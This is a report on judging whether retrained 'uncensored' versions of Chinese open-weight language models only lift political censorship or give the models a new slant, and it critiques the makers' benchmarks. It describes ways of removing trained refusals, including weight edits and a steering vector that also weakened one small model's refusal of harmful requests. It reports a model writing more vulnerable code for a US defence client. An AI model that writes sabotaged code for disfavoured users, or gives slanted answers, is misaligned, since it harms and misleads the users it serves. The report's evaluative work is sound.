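# How to Tell Whether Retraining a Language Model Lifted a Restriction or Gave It a New Viewpoint

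## Edited models and the claim that only censorship was removed

Since early 2025, some companies and independent developers have altered language models released by Chinese firms so that the models discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the political status of Taiwan, and have published the altered versions as "uncensored". Most of these developers say they removed only the censorship, which may well be true in some cases. But a model that starts answering has to answer from some point of view, and the alteration may have supplied it. An evaluator has to determine whether the alteration only lifted a restriction or also gave the model a new viewpoint, on Chinese politics or any other subject that a developer has trained a model to avoid.

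Developers build a language model in two stages. In base training, or pretraining, a program uses an enormous body of text to adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts well how a text continues. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice but has no settled habit of answering questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, to teach it what to answer and what to decline. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives this history for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose post-training took place under state-mandated constraints. DeepSeek's own app adds a filter on the company's servers, which interrupts or overwrites replies on sensitive subjects. Someone who downloads the model gets the habits from post-training,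 which are stored in the weights, but not the filter.

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can also change the model, either by training it further or by altering the weights directly. Such a change is a post-training edit. The model is the "original model" before the edit and the "edited model" after it.

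Many products now depend on models of this kind. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has been downloaded over 3 billion times and that its users include Airbnb and Uber. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services from generating certain content, including content that incites subversion of state power. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article on two recent edits, the rules exempt work that does not serve the public in mainland China and contain no provision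 specifically on publishing weights.

Suppose someone asks why people in Hong Kong protested in 2019, and the original model declines to discuss it. After an edit, the model might reply: "A bill would have let Hong Kong send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Marchers feared for the city's courts, and later demanded free elections and an inquiry into the police. Beijing blamed foreign interference." Or it might reply: "Hong Kongers rose up because the Communist Party was strangling a free city. The democracies should have punished Beijing, and they did far too little." Both replies answer the question, but the second also contains a political judgment and a policy recommendation.

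An edit lifts a restriction if it only stops the model from withholding. It installs a viewpoint if it gives the model a stance, frame or emphasis that the model would not have had if it had only stopped withholding. The tone of a single reply does not show which happened. The model may have learned an angry reply in base training, in which case the edit only uncovered it, and the editors may have written a sober one and trained the model to give it.

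Makers of edited models tend to assume that a sound model lies beneath the censorship. Hartford writes in *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B* that Chinese models often hold a good deal of factual knowledge about sensitive subjects, that post-training suppresses or reframes it, and that a targeted edit can unblock it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* partly disagrees, describing censorship in R1 as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor an unchangeable essence. If there is no neutral core, even removing the restriction perfectly exposes some viewpoint, and makers who promise neutral answers are promising more than that removal can deliver.

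### Three sets of edits and their makers' tests

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025 as a version of DeepSeek's R1 without Chinese Communist Party censorship. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, built a detector for censored replies in several languages, and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered such replies, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. They then trained R1 on new answers to such questions. The company has not disclosed the sources of those answers.

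In *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the download, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but its test was narrower. Perplexity assembled over 1,000 questions in several languages and had human annotators and LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) estimate how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" reply. Counting sanitized replies improves on counting only refusals, since a model can withhold a great deal while appearing to answer. But both measures detect only replies that say too little. A reply that said too much, or gave only one side, would have passed, so the test does not support the claim that the information is "unbiased".

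Microsoft released its own edit of R1 two months later. *MAI-DS-R1* describes training on about 350,000 examples in many languages, covering topics "with reported biases", plus 110,000 examples meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. To test the model, Microsoft wrote 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages and measured the share it answered. Microsoft also rated how relevant each reply was to the question from 0 to 4, a score it calls satisfaction, so that fluent text about something else earns no credit.

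The original R1 answered 30.7% of the prompts, R1 1776 answered 99.1% and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%. Their relevance scores were 1.68, 2.76 and 3.62. The two edited models answered nearly the same share of prompts but differed widely in relevance, which is good evidence that the answer rate alone is an incomplete measure. However, Microsoft ran this comparison against a competitor's model, using its own prompts and an internal measure. Neither the answer rate nor the relevance score measures slant. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from its training data and from the original R1, but the warning does not cover biases that the 350,000 new examples might have added.

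Other results that Microsoft published help test whether an edit changes only what it targets. On a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese, the original R1 got 88.0% right, MAI-DS-R1 90.0% and R1 1776 only 79.6%, although Perplexity had reported that its edit left reasoning intact. MAI-DS-R1 also complied with 20.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, against 44.1% for the original. Microsoft intended this second change and said so, but it means the same edit loosened one set of refusals and tightened another. Any political comparison of MAI-DS-R1 with the original R1 is therefore between models that also differ in other ways.

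The most recent releases are edited versions of Qwen. The company Interpretic AI published one, based on Qwen3.8-27B, on 31 October 2026. Interpretic tested the model in Chinese with a set of political questions that two researchers had published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, and had a language model judge whether each reply was censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the original model gave censored replies to 98 of the set's 113 politically sensitive questions, and the edited model to 4. Interpretic does not name the judge or say whether a person checked any of its verdicts, and it has published neither a paper nor code. The company cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, but it does not mention that a correct answer can still be one-sided.

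Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs models for organisations that use them, published two edits in the same month and used a broader test. Its 500-question benchmark, CCPC-500, counts a reply as a failure if it contains censorship, bias or propaganda. The share of failures fell from 46.6% to 4.0% for an edited Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, and from 89.8% to 2.8% for an edited Qwen3.6. The score includes slant, but Luria, writing for Hirundo, describes the failures on Qwen3.6 as answers that were "censored or CCP-aligned", so the slant it measures is towards the Chinese Communist Party.

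Hirundo's descriptions of its edit leave unclear whether it only removed a viewpoint or also added one. The company says that it removed the model's alignment with the Party, which would be lifting a restriction, or close to it. But it also calls the result "Westernized", which suggests that the model was given a new allegiance. Outside commentary has the same ambiguity. Uren (2026) wrote that developers can strip Chinese models of their pro-Party bias, but the article's title, *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, suggests that the models also gain a new one.

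Hirundo also reports that its edit changed the model's behaviour outside political questions. When the prompt named a US defence contractor as the client, 70% of the apps the original Qwen3-Coder wrote were vulnerable to attack, compared with 59% when it named a Chinese one. After the edit that gap was no longer statistically significant, although in another comparison the edited model still treated the US contractor significantly differently from a neutral client. Most users would welcome the narrower gap, but it also shows that an edit aimed at political alignment can alter answers to questions that no one had restricted. This report calls that effect spillover.

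### What a partisan model would score

A model trained to answer every question about China with the talking points of a government hostile to Beijing would do well on all four developers' tests. It would pass Perplexity's because talking points are neither evasive nor sanitized. On Microsoft's, it would score close to 100% for answering the prompts and close to 4 out of 4 for staying on the subject. Interpretic's judge would find no censorship, and Hirundo's benchmark, which also tests for agreement with the Party, would detect neither. A test of factual accuracy would lower the model's score only where the talking points are false, and competent propaganda consists largely of carefully chosen true statements.

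A partisan model might even outscore a careful one. A judge looking for sanitized replies could easily score a blunt denunciation above an answer that hedges, or one that sets out Beijing's position at length before giving the evidence against it.

An edit from November 2026 comes close to this imagined case, because its maker openly set out to change the model's values. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) presents a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained "to reinforce Western values". Nous Research's test of the model is the most detailed of the makers' tests discussed here. The company wrote 803 prompts on subjects from freedom of expression to the environment, and for each prompt took two to four required facts from a dated source article. An LLM judge, which was not told which model had written a reply, checked whether the reply stated, missed or contradicted each fact. The judge also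 gave each reply a propaganda score from 0 to 2 and had to quote the offending phrase for any score above 0. Before relying on the judge, staff graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the scoring rules three times where the judge's grades differed from their own.

The average score for facts, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 2.32 in the original model to 2.98 in the edited one. The share of replies containing any propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%. These figures are evidence that the edited model states more of what the source articles state. But the fall in propaganda looks just like the falls that Interpretic and Hirundo report, and it comes from a company that does not claim to have only removed something. A steep drop on such a measure is therefore consistent with either lifting a restriction or installing a new viewpoint.

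Nous Research counts a reply as propaganda when it adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, so a reply that adopted Washington's account just as uncritically would score 0. A reply that states all the facts but presents the official Chinese line as equally valid scores 1. That penalty is surely right on some of the 803 prompts, because the official line is false. But on questions of value, such as how far a state should direct its economy, two accounts may each have a serious claim, and the rule penalises a model for saying so. The required facts also come from a single body of English-language statutes, news and research reports, which therefore determines what a good answer must mention.

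One test, by a company that did not make any of these edits, goes a little further. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored the replies for "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. Because the scale has a negative half, it can show that a model has moved past the middle. But the middle itself depends on a viewpoint, since one criterion for a pro-China reply is that it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". If a model fully shared that perspective, the scale would not reveal it. Ozerov also found that some unedited Chinese models criticise the Chinese government freely. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its reply with "Yes". Original models differ in how critical they already are, so a critical reply that is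 new in one edited model may have been present in another before it was edited.

### The charge of a swapped slant, and outside checks

*DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency*, a post on a personal blog, argues that Perplexity replaced one form of censorship with another and imposed a "Western-centric narrative". Its main evidence is the model's name, which alludes to the American Declaration of Independence. It also cites three secondary articles, but it quotes none of the model's answers. The name may be a clue to what Perplexity wanted the release to stand for, but it provides very little evidence of how the model explains the Hong Kong protests. The charge is therefore unproven, but Perplexity's published test could not have refuted it because the test did not measure whether the model had a new slant.

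The most substantial outside check on R1 1776 also leaves open whether retraining gave the model a new viewpoint. *R1dacted* (2025) gave the edited model 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored and found none of the original's censorship patterns in the replies. Two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, then rated the factual accuracy of those replies at 41.83% and 37.5%. The results confirm that the restriction was gone, at least on these prompts, but the accuracy scores cast doubt on Perplexity's promise of accurate and factual answers. The scores do not show whether the errors favour Beijing, go against it, or are random. The study also rated the replies' agreement with those of another OpenAI model at 30.17%. A higher figure would not have been evidence against slant, because an edited model could earn it by adopting the American model's viewpoint.

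The October 2026 edits of Qwen have had less scrutiny. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no third-party replication of either company's figures as of 1 November, and both companies' figures favor models they publish themselves.

Some makers have published more material that outsiders can use to check their claims. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) claims "identical behavior on non-censored prompts", and the company released its test questions and code with the model. Its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) makes the looser claim that the edit did not degrade the models' core knowledge or reasoning. The claim of identical behaviour is more useful because anyone can test it by running the original and edited models on questions that both answer and looking for differences. Nous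 Research has also published its prompts, required facts, judge instructions and training data. A sceptic could keep all 803 prompts, rewrite the propaganda rule so that it also counts uncritical adoption of an opposing government's account, and score both models again.

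## What counts as a restriction

Multiverse claims that its edited model behaves identically to the original on "non-censored prompts", but which prompts those are depends on what counts as censorship. If only refusals count, the edited model should still give a government slogan wherever the original did. If slogans count too, it should give some other answer, and somebody has to decide what a good one would be.

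A restriction is a trained tendency to withhold an answer, or part of one, on a given topic. Language models withhold answers in at least four ways: refusal, evasion, omission and substitution.

A refusal is a statement that the model will not answer, or an empty response. *R1dacted* gives an example in which DeepSeek's R1, asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, apologised and said it could not answer.

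In an evasion, the model replies but talks about something else, or stays so vague that the user learns nothing. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) includes an example, written for its LLM judge, in which a user asks how authoritarian governments suppress dissent, and the model mentions "various administrative measures" in ancient Rome and recommends some textbooks.

In an omission, the model addresses the question but leaves out something that any informed answer would include. The same judge's instructions contain a long reply about Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes Chinese New Year lanterns, parades and dumplings but never mentions the protests or the crackdown. This reply could also count as an evasion, and coders will disagree about such cases.

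In a substitution, the model gives an official account instead of an answer. When a user asked R1 for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and described reunification under the Communist Party as something to look forward to.

These kinds of withholding differ in how much a coder must know to detect them. A refusal is usually plain from the reply alone. To detect an evasion, the coder must compare the reply with the question. To detect an omission, the coder needs a list of what an informed answer contains. To detect a substitution, the coder must know the official account and judge whether the reply adopts it or merely reports it. For example, "Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China" accurately reports the official account without adopting it, and a good answer might well include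 it.

### An official account is already a viewpoint

R1's reply about Taiwan has every part of a viewpoint: a stance (against independence), a frame (separatism is the problem and reunification the remedy) and a salience (it covers only Beijing's position and omits the movement's own history). If an edit removes this reply, the model has to produce other text about Taiwan, which will differ in stance, frame or salience, whereas an edit that removes a refusal adds an answer where there was none. Removing the Taiwan reply therefore cannot only lift a restriction, because it changes the viewpoint as well as ending the withholding.

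The change may be welcome, and the new answer may be the one the model would have given if its developer had never trained it on the official line. In that case, the editors added no viewpoint of their own. To establish that, an evaluator has to examine the answers that replaced the official ones, because a fall in the number of official answers does not show it.

The official reply gives users of the original model a viewpoint, even if it is only a script laid over the model. One could object that removing such a script is no different from removing a refusal, and there is some evidence for this. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but *R1dacted* reports that the model skipped this step both when it refused and when it gave the official line. This suggests that R1 produces both kinds of reply by a shortcut, and that an ordinary answer might appear once the shortcut is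 gone. However, this evidence does not show what the ordinary answer would be.

When R1 censors, it also substitutes answers far more often than it refuses. On the censored prompts in *R1dacted*, 97.3% of R1's replies were stock answers favourable to China and 2.7% were explicit refusals. *R1dacted* kept only prompts that R1 censored, so these figures describe how R1 censors but not how often. They suggest that anyone who edits R1 to discuss these subjects is mostly replacing one account with another.

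Newer models may have moved further from refusing toward steering their answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that they steered the framing of their answers far more often than they refused. Within the Qwen family, refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while the steering score reached its maximum. A test that counted only refusals would have classified the unedited Qwen3.5 as uncensored. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Chinese models that process images as well as text.

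### A refusal score that includes official accounts

García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing widened the definition of refusal because searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" did not work. Current Chinese models often reply with propaganda instead. The researchers needed to know which prompts a model refused so that they could compute a steering vector and measure its effect. A steering vector is a small quantity added to the model's internal activations while it writes, which pushes it away from the state in which it tends to refuse without changing its weights.

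So they used an LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. For each prompt they generated five answers, and the judge labelled each answer +1 if it was a refusal and −1 if it was not. They then took a weighted average of the labels:

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅

Here z is an answer's label and w is its weight, which is larger for answers the model was more likely to produce. The weights add up to 1. A prompt counts as refused if c is above zero, and the headline score is the percentage of refused prompts.

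The judge's instructions list twelve categories of refusal. Some are refusals in the ordinary sense, and several are evasions, such as feigned ignorance and extreme vagueness. One, "Propaganda Replacement / Official Narrative Enforcement", is substitution. Even garbled text counts as a refusal. This definition is reasonable for finding every prompt on which a user fails to get an answer, but much less suitable for finding out what an edit did.

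On 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics, the score for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking fell from 92.35% (314 prompts) to 23.82% (81 prompts). That drop of 233 prompts would be the same whether the edit mostly produced answers where the model had given none or mostly replaced official accounts with different ones. Separate counts for the four kinds of withholding, before and after the edit, would show which happened.

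The score is also better at detecting slant towards Beijing than slant against it. The judge is instructed to look for patterns of refusal and not to assess whether a reply is factually correct. One example prompt asks for a "propaganda assault" blaming the Party's campaigns of 1964 for later famines and purges. A dry reply about administrative procedures counts as a refusal, so a model could pass by writing the propaganda. Another category, "biased framing", could catch a distorted attack on China, but its Chinese example is a reply that plays down the Tiananmen crackdown.

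García-Ferrero and colleagues nevertheless claim that the altered model shows no "anti-chinese viewpoint" and does not answer Beijing's propaganda with anti-Beijing propaganda. They base this on one printed answer to a question about what young Chinese people think of their political system. The original model had cited official surveys showing strong support and recommended official publications. The altered model described pride in economic growth and trust in the government's handling of crises, then frustration over housing costs, competition for jobs and the lack of a say in decisions. It concluded that young people generally think the system works and want it to work better.

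That answer is plainly not anti-Chinese, and a critic of Beijing might find it rather generous. But the researchers selected this one answer, and the question invites a mixed reply. The model might write quite differently about Xinjiang or Taiwan. The paper also states that the altered models "often" give well-balanced answers, and it prints two, this one and a timeline of the Tiananmen protests, which the original model had refused to give. The claim may be true, but supporting it requires measuring stance across many answers, and the researchers say that their evaluation measured refusal, not factual accuracy.

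Their better argument is that a steering vector can only bring out what the model has already learned, and nobody wrote new answers for it to imitate. This rules out the most direct way of installing a viewpoint, but the model's slant could still change, since a large model has learned many accounts of Chinese politics and the vector may favour some of them. The researchers computed the vector by contrasting refused prompts with answered ones, and official accounts fell on the refused side. Pushing the model away from that side may therefore push it away from Beijing's position as well as from refusal.

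### Refusals, short answers and false answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, distinguished several signs of withholding. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (Llama 2, an uncensored version of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions covered events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each model received each question in 100 separate conversations, though Ernie Bot completed fewer.

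Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. This large difference is easy to check because the counting rule is simple.

Short answers may be a sign that a model is leaving things out. The Chinese models generally wrote less, and BaiChuan averaged only 172 characters. Refusals are short, so Pan and Xu's supplement repeats the count without them. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average, but the gap now depended heavily on GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters. ChatGLM averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's average of about 390.

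Comparing answer lengths within each model is more informative. The supplement also gives lengths for 30 less sensitive questions. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on those and about 400 on the full set, excluding refusals, a drop of nearly a third. GPT-4o's answers were only about 12% shorter on the full set. This suggests DeepSeek writes less on sensitive subjects even when it answers, though we can't tell from length what it left out.

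Pan and Xu's third measure was complete inaccuracy, meaning that a response missed the essential facts. A correct response about Gao Yu, for example, must say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. (Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of this comparison because they sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.) BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but gave completely inaccurate answers far less often, so a ranking by refusals alone would have made DeepSeek look much less restricted than it was.

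Completely inaccurate answers took three forms. In a refutation, the model disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model said no official information in China identified him as one. In an avoidance, the model left out the key information. Asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In a fabrication, the model made something up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

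The avoidance omits an answer and substitutes the government's description of its own policy. The refutation evades the question by appealing to official sources. The fabrication is harder to classify, because no government maintains that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist and the model may have lacked information about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some inaccurate answers come from gaps in training data. Such a gap is not a restriction as defined here, and an edit that only stops a model from withholding information would not fill it.

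Pan and Xu used the 30 less sensitive questions to check whether Chinese models simply perform worse in general. These questions concern people such as Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong, various laws, and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese and American models differed much less on these questions, which is good evidence against explanations such as weaker technology or different customers. But Pan and Xu chose subjects on which the government permits discussion or publicises its own account, so a model has an official account to give on them. A long official biography of Xi Jinping would not count as a refusal or as completely inaccurate, so low scores on these questions do not show that the models were free of substitution.

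The researchers also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned some of their tendency to refuse from censored Chinese text. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so training text alone probably does not explain the results. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules of August 2023, refused least, but its academic origins might also explain that.

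### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

Pan and Xu had to decide what a correct answer contained. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, instead compared R1's final answers with the reasoning it wrote first. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, taken from articles that were censored in China and archived by the news organisation China Digital Times.

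R1 returned an error message or a blank reply on only 12 topics (1.9%). It changed the subject on another 72 (11.1%), counting cases where its reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Neither happened on 20 control topics such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

The 11.1% figure is a rough measure of evasion. An answer that used synonyms throughout would count as off-topic, while R1's reply about Taiwan would count as on-topic because it repeats the word "Taiwan". The measure misses most substitution, so the true share of topics on which R1 withheld something is probably higher. Qiu and colleagues also queried R1 through DeepSeek's servers, where a filter rejected four of the prompts, so those four cases are not evidence about the downloadable weights.

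To look for subtler changes, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "objective" often appeared in V3's replies and not in R1's. On broad social themes, R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek suppresses critical language and puts propaganda in its place.

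The evidence for propaganda is weak. "Innovation" is a common word, and a model can use it without adopting anyone's position. The comparison also has a problem. V3 received only the reasoning, and the words most often missing from R1's answers include "comment", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which suggests that V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning instead of answering a question about China. V3 also has its own restrictions. *R1dacted* found that V3 gave a stock pro-China answer to 12.92% of the prompts that R1 censored.

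### Topic censorship and general caution

A model may also withhold an answer because it is generally cautious about politics or risky requests. If a prompt set also triggers this general caution, a restriction looks larger than it is. *R1dacted* found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined around 83% of the 1,156 prompts in a public set on sensitive topics about the Chinese Communist Party, because many were requests for something harmful. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard a refusal rate of 30% to 40% on their 340 prompts as a reasonable target, since some of those prompts could incite insurrection.

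*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to separate censorship from caution. It tests whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A model that rarely complies might be recognising propaganda, or it might be avoiding politics. As a control, the benchmark also includes requests for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and about 50 well-founded claims critical of China.

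DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 88% of the harmless requests and 24% of the critical ones, partly because Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of 200 prompts. But GLM 5.2, also Chinese, showed only a small difference, complying with 99% of the harmless requests and 92% of the critical ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of the critical ones, which indicates general caution and no special protection for China.

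The harmless facts are an imperfect control because they are less contentious than the claims about China. OpenAI's models also complied less with the critical claims, by 12 to 18 percentage points. A drop of that size may reflect a general tendency to avoid controversy, but DeepSeek's 78-point drop almost certainly reflects something more. Criticisms of other governments would have been a better control.

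Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled for this by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and setting each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of the fictional ones. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed a user in a Chinese city towards official channels.

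These models refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign or fictional places, which is a fair estimate of their general caution about political activity. The additional 60 percentage points or so in their refusal rate for requests set in China reflect caution specific to China. Four American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so sensitivity to China is not unique to models from Chinese developers.

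Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government and 23.6% of requests to express support for it. A prompt set made up mostly of opinion questions would therefore understate the restriction, and it could miss a change that affected only requests to organise.

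The language of the test matters too. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests deflected without refusing outright, compared with 2% in English. An edit tested only in English, or only for refusals, could leave much of this evasion in place unnoticed.

An evaluator could give an original model and its edited version the same matched requests, some set in China and some elsewhere. If the edited model refused fewer of the requests set in China but just as many of the others, the edit would have removed a restriction on a topic. If it refused fewer of both, the edit would have made the model less cautious in general. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the second outcome is a risk in small models. Their method kept the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate for harmful requests at 99%, but it cut the rate in a 4-billion-parameter version from 99% to 55%.

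## What counts as a frame, and how to code one

After retraining, a model can answer every prompt in a test but explain events differently than before. Its answers may identify a different problem, place the blame on someone else or favour a different solution. Researchers who study the news call these choices framing and have spent decades developing ways to record them.

Researchers still widely use the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many sentences do none. Entman's example is the cold war frame that long dominated American foreign news. Reports in that frame treated a civil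 war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Before the Gulf War of 1991, according to Entman, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Commentators debated those two vigorously, but negotiation rarely came up because no leading politician proposed it. An edited model could likewise argue for and against several options that all come from one side's list. To notice this, a coder needs a list of possible causes and remedies that includes more than the answers mention.

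### Frame, stance, error and tone

Suppose a town bans smoking in bars and a user asks a model what happened. The model might reply: "The town banned smoking in bars in March. Staff used to breathe customers' smoke for whole shifts, and air tests now find much less of it. Inspectors visit every month." Or it might reply: "The town banned smoking in bars in March. Smokers now go home earlier, and waiters have lost some of their tips. The council may pay for outdoor seating."

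The two replies frame the ban differently, although neither supports or opposes it or uses a loaded word. In the reply about health, the problem is smoke in workers' lungs, the cause is customers who smoke, and the remedy is inspection. In the reply about tips, the problem is lost income, the cause is the ban itself, and the remedy is public money. If every statement in both replies is true, a fact-checker would pass both, and so would a judge looking for propaganda.

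Dating the town's ban to April instead of March would add a factual error without changing the frame. Calling the bars "filthy" would change the tone. Some errors alter the frame, such as a false claim about who caused a death, so a coder should record the error and the frame separately.

Stance is harder to separate from frame, because a moral judgement or a remedy often expresses a stance. But two answers can both support the ban and frame it differently, one arguing that workers have a right to clean air and the other that cleaner bars attract families. Answers with the same frame can also take different stances, as when both treat lost tips as the problem but only one concludes that the council should repeal the ban.

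A neutral answer can still influence its readers through its frame. Entman cites survey research by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman also criticised coders who simply add up the positive and negative statements in a text. Such a count would give the two replies about the smoking ban much the same score.

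### Emphasis and rewording

The best-known framing experiment tests something narrower, the effect of giving the same information in different words. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as "400 people will die".

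De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, argues that this model fits politics poorly, because few political issues reduce to two identical scenarios. People who argue about oil drilling talk about petrol prices, jobs, the environment or dependence on foreign energy, and each brings in different facts. De Vreese calls a frame "an emphasis in salience of different aspects of a topic". The two replies about the smoking ban differ in emphasis, which most codebooks record. But these codebooks would usually miss an edit that changed "seven in ten residents accept the ban" to "three in ten residents reject it". An evaluator who suspects rewording has to compare figures and names directly.

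The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested politically associated terms in questions whose substance stayed the same, and the models' answers moved towards the side the terms suggested. Political assumptions built into a question moved the answers further in all seven models of the main analysis. The original and edited models therefore need identical prompts. If one prompt says "reunification" and the other "annexation", the difference between the answers may come from the prompts.

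### Three ways to build a codebook

In *Framing European Politics*, Semetko and Valkenburg (2000) began with five frames that earlier studies had found in the news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They wrote 20 yes-or-no questions, at least three for each frame. One question for the economic frame is whether the story mentions financial gains or losses, now or in the future. Four coders answered the questions for Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around a European summit in 1997.

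Semetko and Valkenburg then checked which questions belonged together using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The questions formed the five expected groups, and they dropped two questions that fitted badly. A story's score for a frame is the average of its answers to that frame's remaining questions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a story with two yeses on the three conflict questions scores 0.67 for conflict. Responsibility was the most common frame, with an average score of 0.50, and morality was the least common, at 0.02. In a sample of 100 stories, the coders agreed on 92% to 100% of answers, depending on the question.

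Other researchers can easily repeat this procedure, but it finds only the frames on its list, and the scores leave out a lot. A high responsibility score means that a story presents some level of government as responsible for a problem or able to solve it, but the score doesn't record which government. An answer blaming Beijing for the tension over Taiwan could score the same as one blaming Washington.

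*Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 broad dimensions that could apply to any policy issue, such as economics, morality, fairness, legality, security, and health and safety, plus "Other". Coders mark each passage that uses a dimension, and a passage can have more than one. They then choose one primary frame for the whole text, the one a reader is most likely to remember. In a separate step, they record whether the text is for, against or neutral, which the codebook calls "tone" and this report calls "stance".

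The written rules settle many awkward cases. A story about waiters losing tips under a smoking ban counts as economics. If a church punishes a priest for supporting same-sex marriage, the primary frame is morality, not crime and punishment, because the penalty stays within the church. Boydstun and colleagues developed these rules for American newspaper coverage of six issues, so anyone coding answers about China would have to add examples. A dimension shows only which aspect of an issue an answer discusses, so "Trade with China has made Taiwan rich" and "Trade with China has made Taiwan dependent" both count as economics.

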